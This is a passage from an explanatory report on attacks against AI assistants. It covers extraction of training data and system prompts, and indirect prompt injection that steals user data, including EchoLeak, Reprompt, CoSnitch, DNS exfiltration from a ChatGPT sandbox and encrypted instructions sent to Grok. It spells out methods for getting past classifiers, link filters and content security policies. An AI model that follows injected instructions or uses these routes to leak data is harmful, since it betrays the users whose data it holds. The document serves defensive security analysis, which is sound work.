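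An attacker can also use this attack to target a particular document by prompting the model with its opening words. For passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly more than 75% of the time. It did so for 4% of excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles.

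In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted training text without needing to know how it began. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each, and fine-tuned models to turn the summaries back into the original prose. Then they gave the models summaries from books outside the fine-tuning set. A customer might plausibly train a writing assistant on the same task, and so could make the model output training data without intending to.

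The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They collected 100 attempts for each excerpt and removed phrases that the summary had given away. They then marked every word of the book that was part of a run of at least five words matching any attempt. A book's coverage is the share of its words that were marked.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage, and no run exceeded 26 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o and two other models averaged 48.54% on books by other authors, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the first covers GPT-4o alone on all 81 books, while the second pools all three models on the books by other authors. Liu and colleagues say that preliminary tests of the other two models before fine-tuning gave similar results.

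About three-quarters of the words counted in the 49% coverage (76.6%) were in matches of only five to nine words, so the figure is also not equivalent to extracting half a book. Five words in a row can easily be an ordinary phrase, especially with 100 attempts to match it. The researchers compared the books with unrelated text to estimate how much would match by chance, and found a level well below their results.

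Still, only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 words or more, which comes to roughly 3% of an average book. The share was far higher in some cases. With GPT-4o, runs of that length covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman.

Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had only taught the models to write like novelists, so that more of their sentences matched by chance. They fine-tuned on other material and measured the effect on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories barely raised coverage and produced almost no long runs. The team infers that fine-tuning on text a model has already seen makes it able to reproduce other text it memorised. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one test book, and machine-written stories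 differ from Woolf's novels in other ways besides being new to the model.

The cleanest evidence about alignment training comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released its weights from before and after that training. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the same books at three stages:

- The base model reached coverage of up to 92.0%, with runs of up to 2,680 words.
- After alignment training, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%.
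- After fine-tuning the aligned model on Murakami, it was between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of other people's books, so fine-tuning on them can't have added that text to the model. The text must have remained in the weights through alignment training, which had only made the model much less likely to output it. The same pattern appeared with two French novels, although all the fine-tuning was in English.

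### What the attacks mean for private text

Nearly everything these attacks recovered was already public or published, partly because researchers can't check private text and partly because of which texts models memorise. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, books with more ratings on the website Goodreads had higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70), and the three companies' models largely memorised the same books. The key-safe code at Harrow, by contrast, appears in one support ticket.

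An attacker usually also needs to know something about the text. Ahmed and colleagues had to supply a book's opening words, and Liu and colleagues had to know its plot. But this knowledge doesn't have to match the passage that the model produces. In 39.9% of cases where the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a run of more than 20 words, the run came from a different part of the book than the summary described, usually from a passage on a similar theme. Someone who asked Harrow's model about one customer's boiler might similarly get part of another customer's ticket, although nobody has shown this for support tickets.

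The repeated-word attack needed no lead-in text and extracted the most personal data. In the 2025 count, 9.5% of 15,309 diverging outputs contained a phone number or an email address. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 output far more training text overall, but the team found only four phone numbers or email addresses, in three outputs.

The attacks also require different levels of access. A visitor to Harrow's website could try odd requests or thousands of prompt variants, but couldn't fine-tune Harrow's model, because only Harrow's account can do that. The visitor could pay to fine-tune the developer's original model, but that model was never trained on the tickets. The fine-tuning attack therefore mainly threatens the developer's own training text, unless somebody gets into Harrow's account.

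For a company in Harrow's position, experiments on private text added by fine-tuning are more relevant than any of the book results. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan considered an attacker who has copies of the emails with the personal details blacked out, for example because a court ordered their release. The attacker gives the model a redacted email and has it fill in the blanks.

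One of the models, LLaDA 8B, filled in 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, up from 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning. Wang and Asokan take the difference as proof that the model was recalling its training text. That conclusion is too strong for the email addresses, because fine-tuning could also have taught the model how Enron formed addresses from people's names. The phone results are better evidence of recall because a phone number can't be worked out from a name.

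Ordinary models, which write from left to right, are no safer. After the same fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 7B produced 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone, and about 50% when the attacker generated 16 candidates and chose the one that best fitted the text after the gap. All these models were small, and the researchers trained them in a way meant to cause measurable memorisation, so the percentages don't predict how much a commercial product would leak.

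In a separate test on passages from The Pile, LLaDA models completed fewer than 1% of 100-token passages word for word, even with half the tokens supplied. So a model that can reproduce almost none of its training documents can still fill in a missing detail when the attacker supplies all the surrounding text. If Harrow gave redacted tickets to a regulator and someone leaked them, each ticket would be a nearly ideal prompt for recovering the code Harrow had blacked out.

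Further training may not remove memorized data. After training LLaDA on the emails, Wang and Asokan gave it a round of general instruction training, much as a developer might before releasing a product. It then recovered fewer email addresses, but in three of the four kinds of test it recovered as many phone numbers as before or slightly more. They suggest that the new training partly overwrites email addresses because they resemble ordinary language, while phone numbers survive because strings of digits bear little resemblance to it.

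*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that further training on unrelated facts let testers extract more memorised personal data from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Extraction of decoy details stayed about the same, so the model had apparently not just become more likely to supply any detail testers asked for.

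## Extracting hidden instructions and retrieved documents by asking

Text in the context is usually easier to extract than text in the weights, because the context contains the full text and not just traces of it. Suppose a visitor asks Harrow's website assistant for a discount on a new boiler. To stay within the discount limit, the model has to use the line of the system prompt that sets it. A model that can use the line can also repeat, translate or paraphrase it. Many chat products put special markers around the system prompt, but the model still reads the text between them.

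### Direct requests

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often models reveal their prompts when asked. They wrote five short requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and sent each one in a fresh conversation. The hidden prompts came from three public collections, so the team could check the replies. They counted a prompt as leaked if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. On average, the 11 models leaked between 68% and 95% of their prompts. GPT-4, which marks off its system prompt from the rest of the conversation, leaked 86%, for less than a dollar per prompt.

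These models had no instructions to keep the prompt secret and no filter on their replies. The team then added a filter that blocked any reply sharing five words in a row with the prompt, and the success rate fell to zero on GPT-4 and two other models. To get around the filter, they asked models to disguise the text in a reversible way, such as inserting a symbol between words. Llama 2 70B Chat then leaked 68% to 80% of its prompts, depending on the collection. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, leaked almost none because it couldn't follow the instructions. A filter like this gets less effective as models get better at following instructions.

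Translating the request worked on commercial products. Microsoft's Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its prompt, and it refused a request in English, but the same request in Japanese produced what appeared to be the whole prompt.

### Automatically optimised queries

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, used a program to search for the most effective wording. The attacker only has to exchange messages with the target, but also needs an open model to practise on and a set of sample prompts. For each candidate query *q*, the program calculates how likely the practice model is to answer by repeating each sample prompt *e*. It looks for the query with the lowest loss:

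*L*(*q*) = −Σ (1/*nₑ*) log Pr(*e* | *e*, *q*)

The sum runs over the sample prompts, and *nₑ* is the number of tokens in each. The program estimates which token changes in the query would lower the loss and keeps the best ones. Optimising for whole prompts at once tends to get stuck, so the program starts with the first few tokens of each prompt and gradually adds the rest. The attacker then sends several of the finished queries to the target and keeps the text that the replies have in common.

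Hui and colleagues tried this on 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots built on various models. They recovered the exact system prompt from 68% of the applications, compared with 20% using handwritten queries.

### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

An attacker can also work out a prompt without asking for it. In language model inversion, the attacker trains a second model on many prompts and their outputs, then uses it to infer the hidden prompt from the target model's output. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) did this with the probabilities that the target assigned to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the one token that appears in the reply.

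Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that the attacker needs only a small part of that list. At each step, a model computes a list *h* of *D* numbers and derives a score for every token in its vocabulary from it. For any two tokens *i* and *j*,

log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = (*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*) · *h*,

where *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are fixed weights for those tokens. About *D* such ratios are therefore enough to capture all the information in *h*, and the remaining probabilities add nothing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means roughly 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

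The saving made it practical to use many tokens of the reply instead of just the first, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect only later tokens. In tests on ordinary user requests to Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 51% of prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method using probabilities. On a score for wording overlap, where 100 is a perfect match, it averaged 89 for those requests but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system prompts.

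Few attackers can see the token probabilities this requires. Some services let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and an attacker can work out the probabilities by adjusting that setting repeatedly. A service can prevent this by removing the setting. A visitor to Harrow's website cannot see the probabilities or change the setting.

output2prompt, a method from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, needs only text. It puts four ordinary questions to the assistant, for example about what it does and when someone might use it, and collects 64 short answers. Any customer might ask such questions, so a filter for suspicious requests has nothing to catch.

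The method recovers the gist of a prompt but rarely its exact wording. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested it on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, and GPT-4o judged about two-thirds of the reconstructions likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals. The method also misses instructions that ordinary questions don't trigger, such as a rule to change roles when the user types a particular word. At Harrow, it would probably reveal that the assistant sells boilers but not the size of the discount.

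In later work on inversion, *PTP* (2026) trains the second model to write the prompt from the last token to the first. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also considers an attacker trying to recover another user's message, who may have only one answer to work from, whereas an attacker trying to recover a system prompt can keep querying the model.

| Method | Access to the target | What else the attacker needs | What it recovers |
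|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Messages and replies | Nothing | Often the exact wording |
| PLeak | Messages and replies | An open model and sample prompts | Often the exact wording |
| output2prompt | Replies to ordinary questions | A trained second model | The gist |
| Inversion from probabilities | Next-token probabilities | A trained second model | Many user requests exactly, system prompts only roughly |

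### JustAsk

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models questioned about their hidden instructions by a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and carry out a task over many steps. Their system, JustAsk, has 28 tactics, half of which use a single message and half a sequence of messages. Some ask for the instructions in an unusual format. Others use persuasion, such as claiming authority or starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. The researchers wrote the tactics, which stay fixed, and the agent learns which ones to use on each target.

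Before each attempt, the agent scores every tactic:

score = *r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r* is the tactic's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term favours tactics that the agent has rarely used. After ten attempts in total, a tactic that worked in three of six tries scores 1.38, while one that failed in its only try scores 2.15, so the agent tries the second tactic next. It writes a message suited to the target, continues the conversation if the tactic requires it, and updates the tactic's success rate.

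In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported success on all of them. They counted an extraction as successful if the model's answers to repeated and differently worded requests were similar in meaning to each other, with an average score of at least 0.7 (identical texts score 1). The success rate would have been 73.2% with a threshold of 0.8, and 46.3% with 0.85. Only one extraction, from xAI's Grok, was word for word. The researchers rated 68% of the extractions as weak, containing little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

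Learning probably contributed little to this result, since 85% of the models revealed their prompts on the first attempt. It helped in a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt. After five attempts, the best extraction with learning scored 0.867 for similarity to the real prompt, compared with 0.800 for an agent that only made plain requests. But after three attempts, the plain requests scored higher, at 0.801 compared with 0.756.

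Because the prompts were known, JustAsk could also be compared with older methods. With three attempts each on GPT-4o, JustAsk scored 0.727, a catalogue of handwritten requests scored 0.701, and PLeak scored 0.454. On DeepSeek V3, an easier target, the handwritten requests scored 0.950 and JustAsk scored 0.752.

The most convincing check used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users install it as a package, and outsiders had already recovered system prompts from the package's code. JustAsk's version of the prompt for Explore, one of Claude Code's subagents, had a similarity of 0.94 to the one in the package, and both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. JustAsk's extraction from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published. For Codex CLI, a coding tool whose source code is public, the score was only 0.67.

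### Agents that show only their actions

System prompts have grown longer since the early experiments, and many products now show only the model's final result. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested extraction under these conditions in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They gave a GPT-4o chatbot 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to real product prompts of more than 4,000. They also tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer. The agents read the attacker's questions on a web page and typed their answers.

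The ExtraHerO method starts with a template of the sections that system prompts usually contain, such as the assistant's role, tools and procedures. It sends questions about one section at a time. After each reply, a language model identifies what is still missing, which determines the next question. The program stops when replies no longer add new words, and changes its line of questioning when the replies appear to be invented.

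Li and colleagues used three kinds of measure:

- Fidelity is how closely the extracted prompt resembles the original.
- Functionality is how closely an assistant running on the extracted prompt matches the original's behaviour.
- Adversarial utility is how much the extracted prompt improves the success of a later attack.

To assess fidelity, they also measured the share of the original's key terms, such as tool names and restrictions, that appeared in the extraction. On the chatbot, ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of key terms, compared with 20.0% for the best of five other methods. On the agents, it recovered between 4% and 77%, while the other methods recovered none in 24 of 30 tests. These results are better evidence of how hard it is to extract the details of a complex prompt than JustAsk's 100% is.

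Telling a model not to reveal its prompt seems to protect the details better than the gist. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction, the share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, but similarity in meaning fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%. They had not adapted the attack to the defence, so an attacker who did might recover more. Zheng and colleagues tried a similar instruction on four newer models and called it ineffective because it reduced similarity by only 6%. A more elaborate version that described known tactics reduced it by 18.4%. But a similarity score can miss the loss of detail that Li and colleagues found.

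### Checking whether a leaked prompt is real

A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. An outsider can check by comparing several attempts, since invented text should vary while the real prompt stays the same. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this idea on prompts they knew. They trained a small model to compare each extraction with the others and estimate how much of the real prompt it contained. When the estimate was at least 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time in most tests, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca 7B.

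Agreement among a model's answers doesn't show that they are correct, because the model may make the same mistake every time. In the JustAsk experiment, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, yet all 11 counted as successful extractions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on text from other companies' models, which seems more likely than a developer putting a competitor's name in its own system prompt.

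A model reached through an API, the interface that lets software use it directly, may not have a hidden prompt, because customers usually write their own. Its alignment training could still make it describe itself as helpful and honest every time, which makes the weak extractions especially hard to interpret.

Comparing the extracted prompt with the real one is better, provided that it's the right version. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet that lacked three sentences of the published one and had an extra sentence. Extractions in several languages matched each other, so they suspected that Anthropic had updated the prompt after its publication, but they couldn't rule out that the model had made the same error each time.

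Similarity scores can mislead even with the right version. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. On a common similarity measure, an instruction to refuse both tasks scored 96.7 out of 100, while an accurate paraphrase in a different format scored 86.5.

### Documents from retrieval systems

Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents and paste the passages that best match the question into the context. Harrow's website assistant might do this with boiler manuals and, by mistake, an internal price list. Once a passage is in the context, a user can try to get the model to repeat it, as with the system prompt.

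To extract a passage from a document store, the attacker first has to ask something that makes the search software select it. Each reply can draw only on the passages selected for that question, so copying a whole store means asking about many different subjects and combining the replies. How much the attacker can copy depends on the size of the store, the number of passages selected each time and the number of questions the service allows. Success rates for extracting system prompts are therefore a poor guide to how much of a document store would leak.

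A system prompt has to be present in every conversation, but the search software can check a user's permissions before it fetches anything. If Harrow's software never puts the price list into a website visitor's context, no request can extract it from there.

### How much a leaked system prompt matters

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito conclude that prompts are not secrets, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov advise developers not to rely on secret prompts to stop someone from cloning an application. xAI publishes Grok's prompt. Many smaller developers still treat their prompts as secrets. Hui and colleagues found that 55% of 7,165 applications on Poe kept their prompts hidden. If an application runs on another company's model, the prompt may be most of what its developer has to sell.

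Prompts also contain safety instructions. Zheng and colleagues argue that these help an attacker plan, for example by revealing when a model will make an exception to a rule. Li and colleagues tried to measure the benefit by getting their chatbot to print a set sentence against its instructions. This worked 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO.

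That comparison probably exaggerates the value of the leak, because the two requests were also worded differently. When the researchers used output2prompt's reconstructions, which contained almost none of the key terms, the attack still worked 40.7% of the time, so much of the improvement may have come from the new wording.

Developers can keep passwords out of the prompt, since the software around the model can log in to other systems without showing the model the password. Business rules are harder to leave out. Harrow's assistant, for example, can't negotiate within a discount limit it doesn't have. Harrow could let the model propose a price and have ordinary software reject anything too low, but a customer who kept haggling would eventually find the limit anyway.

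## Stealing a user's data through an assistant that reads hostile content

A customer who haggles with Harrow's website assistant can read its replies, so he sees anything it gives away. Stealing the finance manager's email about closing a depot is harder for an outsider, who has no account at Harrow and can't see her chats. But her assistant reads her email, so anyone can get text to it by emailing her.

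### The three-part chain

Suppose the attacker emails her text that tells the assistant to find plans for the depots and send them to an outside server. Harrow's staff assistant has all three capabilities this attack requires: access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and wrote in June 2025 that such attacks had already turned up in a dozen products.

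The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the assistant had no access to confidential messages, it could follow the attacker's instructions but would have nothing worth sending. If it read only messages from colleagues, it would never see the instructions unless a colleague forwarded them. If it had no outbound channel and could only show plain text to the finance manager, it might write the depot plans into its answer, but nobody else would read it. The attacker's email could still be used for fraud in that last case, for example by making the assistant give her the wrong bank account for a supplier.

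Amazon Q for Business, Amazon's workplace assistant, could leak data through links in its answers. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon responded by no longer displaying links.

Most products let an assistant read private data, read content from strangers and send information out, because each ability is useful. One feature often provides two of these. A mailbox, for example, holds both confidential messages and messages from strangers. In *ZombieAgent*, an account of an attack on ChatGPT, the security firm Radware points out that any service a user connects can be both a source of data and a place to plant instructions. If the assistant can also reply to email, the mailbox alone provides all three. In January 2026 the security news site The Hacker News listed prompt injection flaws that could leak data from Notion AI, Slack AI, Claude Cowork and several other assistants.

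### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for company staff, searches the user's mailbox, files and chats and puts what it finds into the context. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw from early 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The attack still required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

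EchoLeak, reported to Microsoft in January 2025, required no click from the user. Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sells protection for AI applications, found the vulnerability. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a single email got past each of Copilot's safeguards.

The email first had to get into the context. Search software of this kind often represents each passage as a point in a mathematical space, with passages on similar subjects close together, and fetches the passages nearest to the user's question. Aim Labs assumed that Copilot's search worked roughly like this. A short email would be a single point and match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that the software would split into pieces. Each piece began as a guide to a different office subject, such as onboarding or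 leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. An employee who asked Copilot about any of those subjects might bring the email into the context.

They also considered altering characters at random, which should scatter the pieces more widely without making them unreadable to the model. On one of OpenAI's models for representing text, an altered passage could score only 0.7 for similarity to the original, lower than the score for two unrelated subjects. They couldn't tune this for Copilot because they didn't know which model its search used.

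Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the language model. The email got past it because its instructions were worded for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. This is hard to defend against because much ordinary business email also tells the recipient to do things.

Copilot's model then followed the instructions to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed Markdown links whose address appears separately from the link text, like a footnote. An attacker could steal the data if the user clicked such a link. To avoid needing a click, Aim Labs had the model write a Markdown image in the same style, because browsers load images automatically.

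The browser also checked images against a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites that images may be loaded from. Microsoft's list excluded the attacker's server but included many Microsoft services, so Aim Labs looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, would do this only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but Teams, its chat service, would do it without one. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the stolen text.

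Copilot also usually names the documents behind an answer, which could have led the employee to the strange email. But the email told its recipient never to mention it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source.

EchoLeak became known as a zero-click attack. The employee never had to open the email or click on anything, but she did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could then take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation and any files or emails Copilot had fetched. Ravia doesn't claim that it could take more, so documents Copilot hadn't fetched were probably safe.

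Microsoft confirmed the flaw and listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It finished the repair in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers did not need to take any action. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The step-by-step account of the attack comes from Aim Labs, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, relies on it to explain how the data got out.

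The theft would have failed if either the classifier or the browser's list had worked. The classifier was meant to keep hostile content out, while the link filter and the browser's list restricted how data could leave. Ravia describes no defense that kept an outsider's email separate from confidential files once both were in the context, and he considers this the central problem. He thinks text from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to data from inside it.

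### New entry points

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo showed that a calendar invitation could carry an attacker's instructions. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Google's assistant, Gemini, reads the titles, times, guests and descriptions of a user's events to answer questions about their schedule. Miggo wrote instructions in an invitation's description and sent the invitation to the target. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the description with the rest of the calendar and followed the instructions. The attacker probably has to guess less than with EchoLeak, since people ask a calendar assistant mostly about their calendar.

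An attacker can also deliver a prompt through a link. Many assistants let a web address include a question, so clicking the link opens the assistant with the question filled in. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how Varonis, a data-security company, used this feature against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt as if the victim had typed it.

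Copilot had two safeguards against sending data to an outside server. It usually wouldn't fetch a web address without a reason, so Taler disguised the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. It also removed sensitive information from the address, but only on the first request, so when Taler told Copilot to do everything twice, the second address still contained a secret phrase. He suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request to save time.

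The attacker's server then replied with further instructions, each to extract another detail, so nobody could tell from the link what the attack would take. The exchange continued even after the user closed the chat. The researchers obtained the user's name, location and details of past conversations, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).

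Emails and invitations reach the model as someone else's text, but here the product put the attacker's first message where the user's own message belongs, so the model couldn't distinguish it from one the user had written. Separating data from instructions wouldn't help with that step, but requiring the user to press Enter would, if they read the prompt first.

Taler reported that Reprompt did not affect the company version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described the same kind of link working on that version's search page. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays answers as it writes them, so by then the browser had already requested the image.

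The browser's list of permitted sites still blocked the attacker's server. In SearchLeak, Varonis got around this with Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was on the list and has a feature that fetches a picture from any address to search for similar ones. EchoLeak had used Teams for the same purpose a year earlier.

In the demonstration, SearchLeak took an email title, which can be valuable if it contains a login code. Varonis says the attack could also reach calendar entries and company files. Microsoft confirmed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports severity scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. For EchoLeak, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 9.3 from Microsoft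 and 7.5 from the database. The scores are not much use for comparing the two attacks, because Microsoft rated EchoLeak much higher while the database rated them the same.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. It reports that a link could fill in a prompt, but the user had to press Enter to run it unless the link also contained an undocumented setting. Varonis learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt immediately. The prompt could search any Gmail, Google Drive or calendar account that the victim had connected. It then had Copilot encode the results in a web address and summarise the page there, and Copilot's request for the page sent the results to the attacker. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password.

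CoSnitch also included a slower attack. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them. Varonis used this to make Copilot say in a later conversation that a known software vulnerability was harmless. Memory also allows the three parts of the chain to be spread across separate chats. If Harrow's dispatcher had the assistant summarise a hostile page on Monday, the instructions could take effect on Friday, when she had it search her email. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes combining memory with data theft in Microsoft's assistants, through flaws that Microsoft has also patched.

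### New outbound channels

In the attack on Gemini, the attacker's instructions told it to summarise the user's meetings for a day, create a new calendar event with the summary in its description, and give the user a harmless answer. Miggo told The Hacker News that many companies' calendar settings would let the attacker see the new event. A filter on web addresses would have had nothing to block, because the attack used no link or image and the data never left the calendar.

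Almost any place an assistant can write and an attacker can read may become an outbound channel. The same article mentions another security firm, Praetorian, which got assistants to write their system prompts in form fields. If Harrow let its assistant add notes to repair jobs, and customers could read those notes online, a hostile customer would have an outbound channel.

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point, describes a less visible channel that got around ChatGPT's controls on outgoing data. ChatGPT can write code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. Web search would not include sensitive chat content in its queries. Custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, could send data to outside services only after the user had seen the destination and approved.

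The sandbox could still look up domain names. When a computer looks up a name, the request passes through a chain of servers until it reaches one that holds the answer. For the attacker's domain, the attacker runs that server. The attacker can therefore have the sandbox look up a made-up name that begins with a piece of stolen text and ends with the attacker's domain. The attacker's server receives the text even if the lookup fails or returns something meaningless. Longer material takes many lookups, and the attacker's server reassembles the pieces.

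The replies could carry information back into the sandbox. Check Point used them to send commands, which ran there, outside the chat and its safety checks.

The attack required the victim either to paste a prompt into ChatGPT or to use a GPT with the attacker's instructions built in. An attacker might advertise the prompt as a productivity tip or a way to unlock paid features. Check Point demonstrated the second method with a GPT that posed as a doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, so an attacker may not need the original file.

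OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished the repair on February 20, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

In September, Check Point reported a second channel, between the sandboxes of different ChatGPT accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the sandboxes couldn't contact each other, but they all installed software from one internal store. Any sandbox could attach text to an item in the store, text that any other sandbox could read.

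To use this, the attacker left instructions on an item and sent the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT followed the instructions, retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store, while answering the victim's question as usual. The attacker collected the email from another ChatGPT account. Blocking the sandbox's internet access would not have stopped the theft, because the data reached the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems.

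### Encrypted instructions

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a way to hide an attacker's instructions by encrypting them. The attacker puts the encrypted text on a web page, along with the key and directions for decrypting it. When a user asks Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise the page, Grok runs code to decrypt the text and follows the instructions inside. Adversa AI reports that this sent the user's chat history to the attacker without warning the user or requiring any further action from them.

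Attackers have long disguised instructions in simple codes that a model can read without running a program. Strongly encrypted instructions require a program to decrypt, so a filter that only reads the page can't recover them, even if the page includes the key. When Grok decrypts the instructions, they appear as the output of its own code. Adversa AI argues that the model treats such output as more trustworthy than text from a web page.

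This is a weakness in where the filter is placed. A filter that also checked the sandbox's output would at least receive the instructions in plain language, though it might fail to detect them for other reasons, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak. Adversa AI recommends tracking where text came from and restricting any action based on fetched or decrypted content.

Adversa AI told xAI about the attack in June 2026 and says it still worked on August 19. The firm has withheld the working text, which protects users but makes the claim harder to check. It also used the technique on Gemini, to get content that the model normally refuses to produce rather than to steal data. The technique was much less successful there by August than in June.

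### Confirmation and repair

| Attack | What the user did | Data obtained in tests | Who confirmed the flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked a question that retrieved the email | Sensitive text from the context | Microsoft | May 2025 |
| Calendar invitation, Gemini | Asked about their schedule | Summary of private meetings | Google, according to CyberInsider, a security news site | In place when Miggo published in January 2026 |
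| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Name, location, details of past chats | Microsoft | By January 14, 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | Email title | Microsoft | By June 15, 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Clicked a link, or asked for a summary of a web page to plant a memory | Full emails, including a password | Microsoft | August 18, 2026 |
| Domain-name lookups, ChatGPT | Pasted a prompt or used a hostile GPT | Patient's name and medical assessment | OpenAI, according to Check Point | February 20, 2026 |
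| Shared software store, ChatGPT | Used a hostile prompt or shared conversation | Email from a connected Gmail account | OpenAI, according to Check Point | OpenAI shut down the store by September 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions, Grok | Asked for a summary of a web page | Chat history | Only Adversa AI's own account | None by August 19, 2026, according to Adversa AI |

Each of the companies that found these flaws sells security products. A developer's confirmation is good evidence that a flaw existed, but not that an attacker could have done everything the finder claims. The SearchLeak demonstration took one email title, while Varonis's list of possible losses includes salaries and acquisition plans. Those larger losses are plausible because Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, but the demonstration didn't show them.

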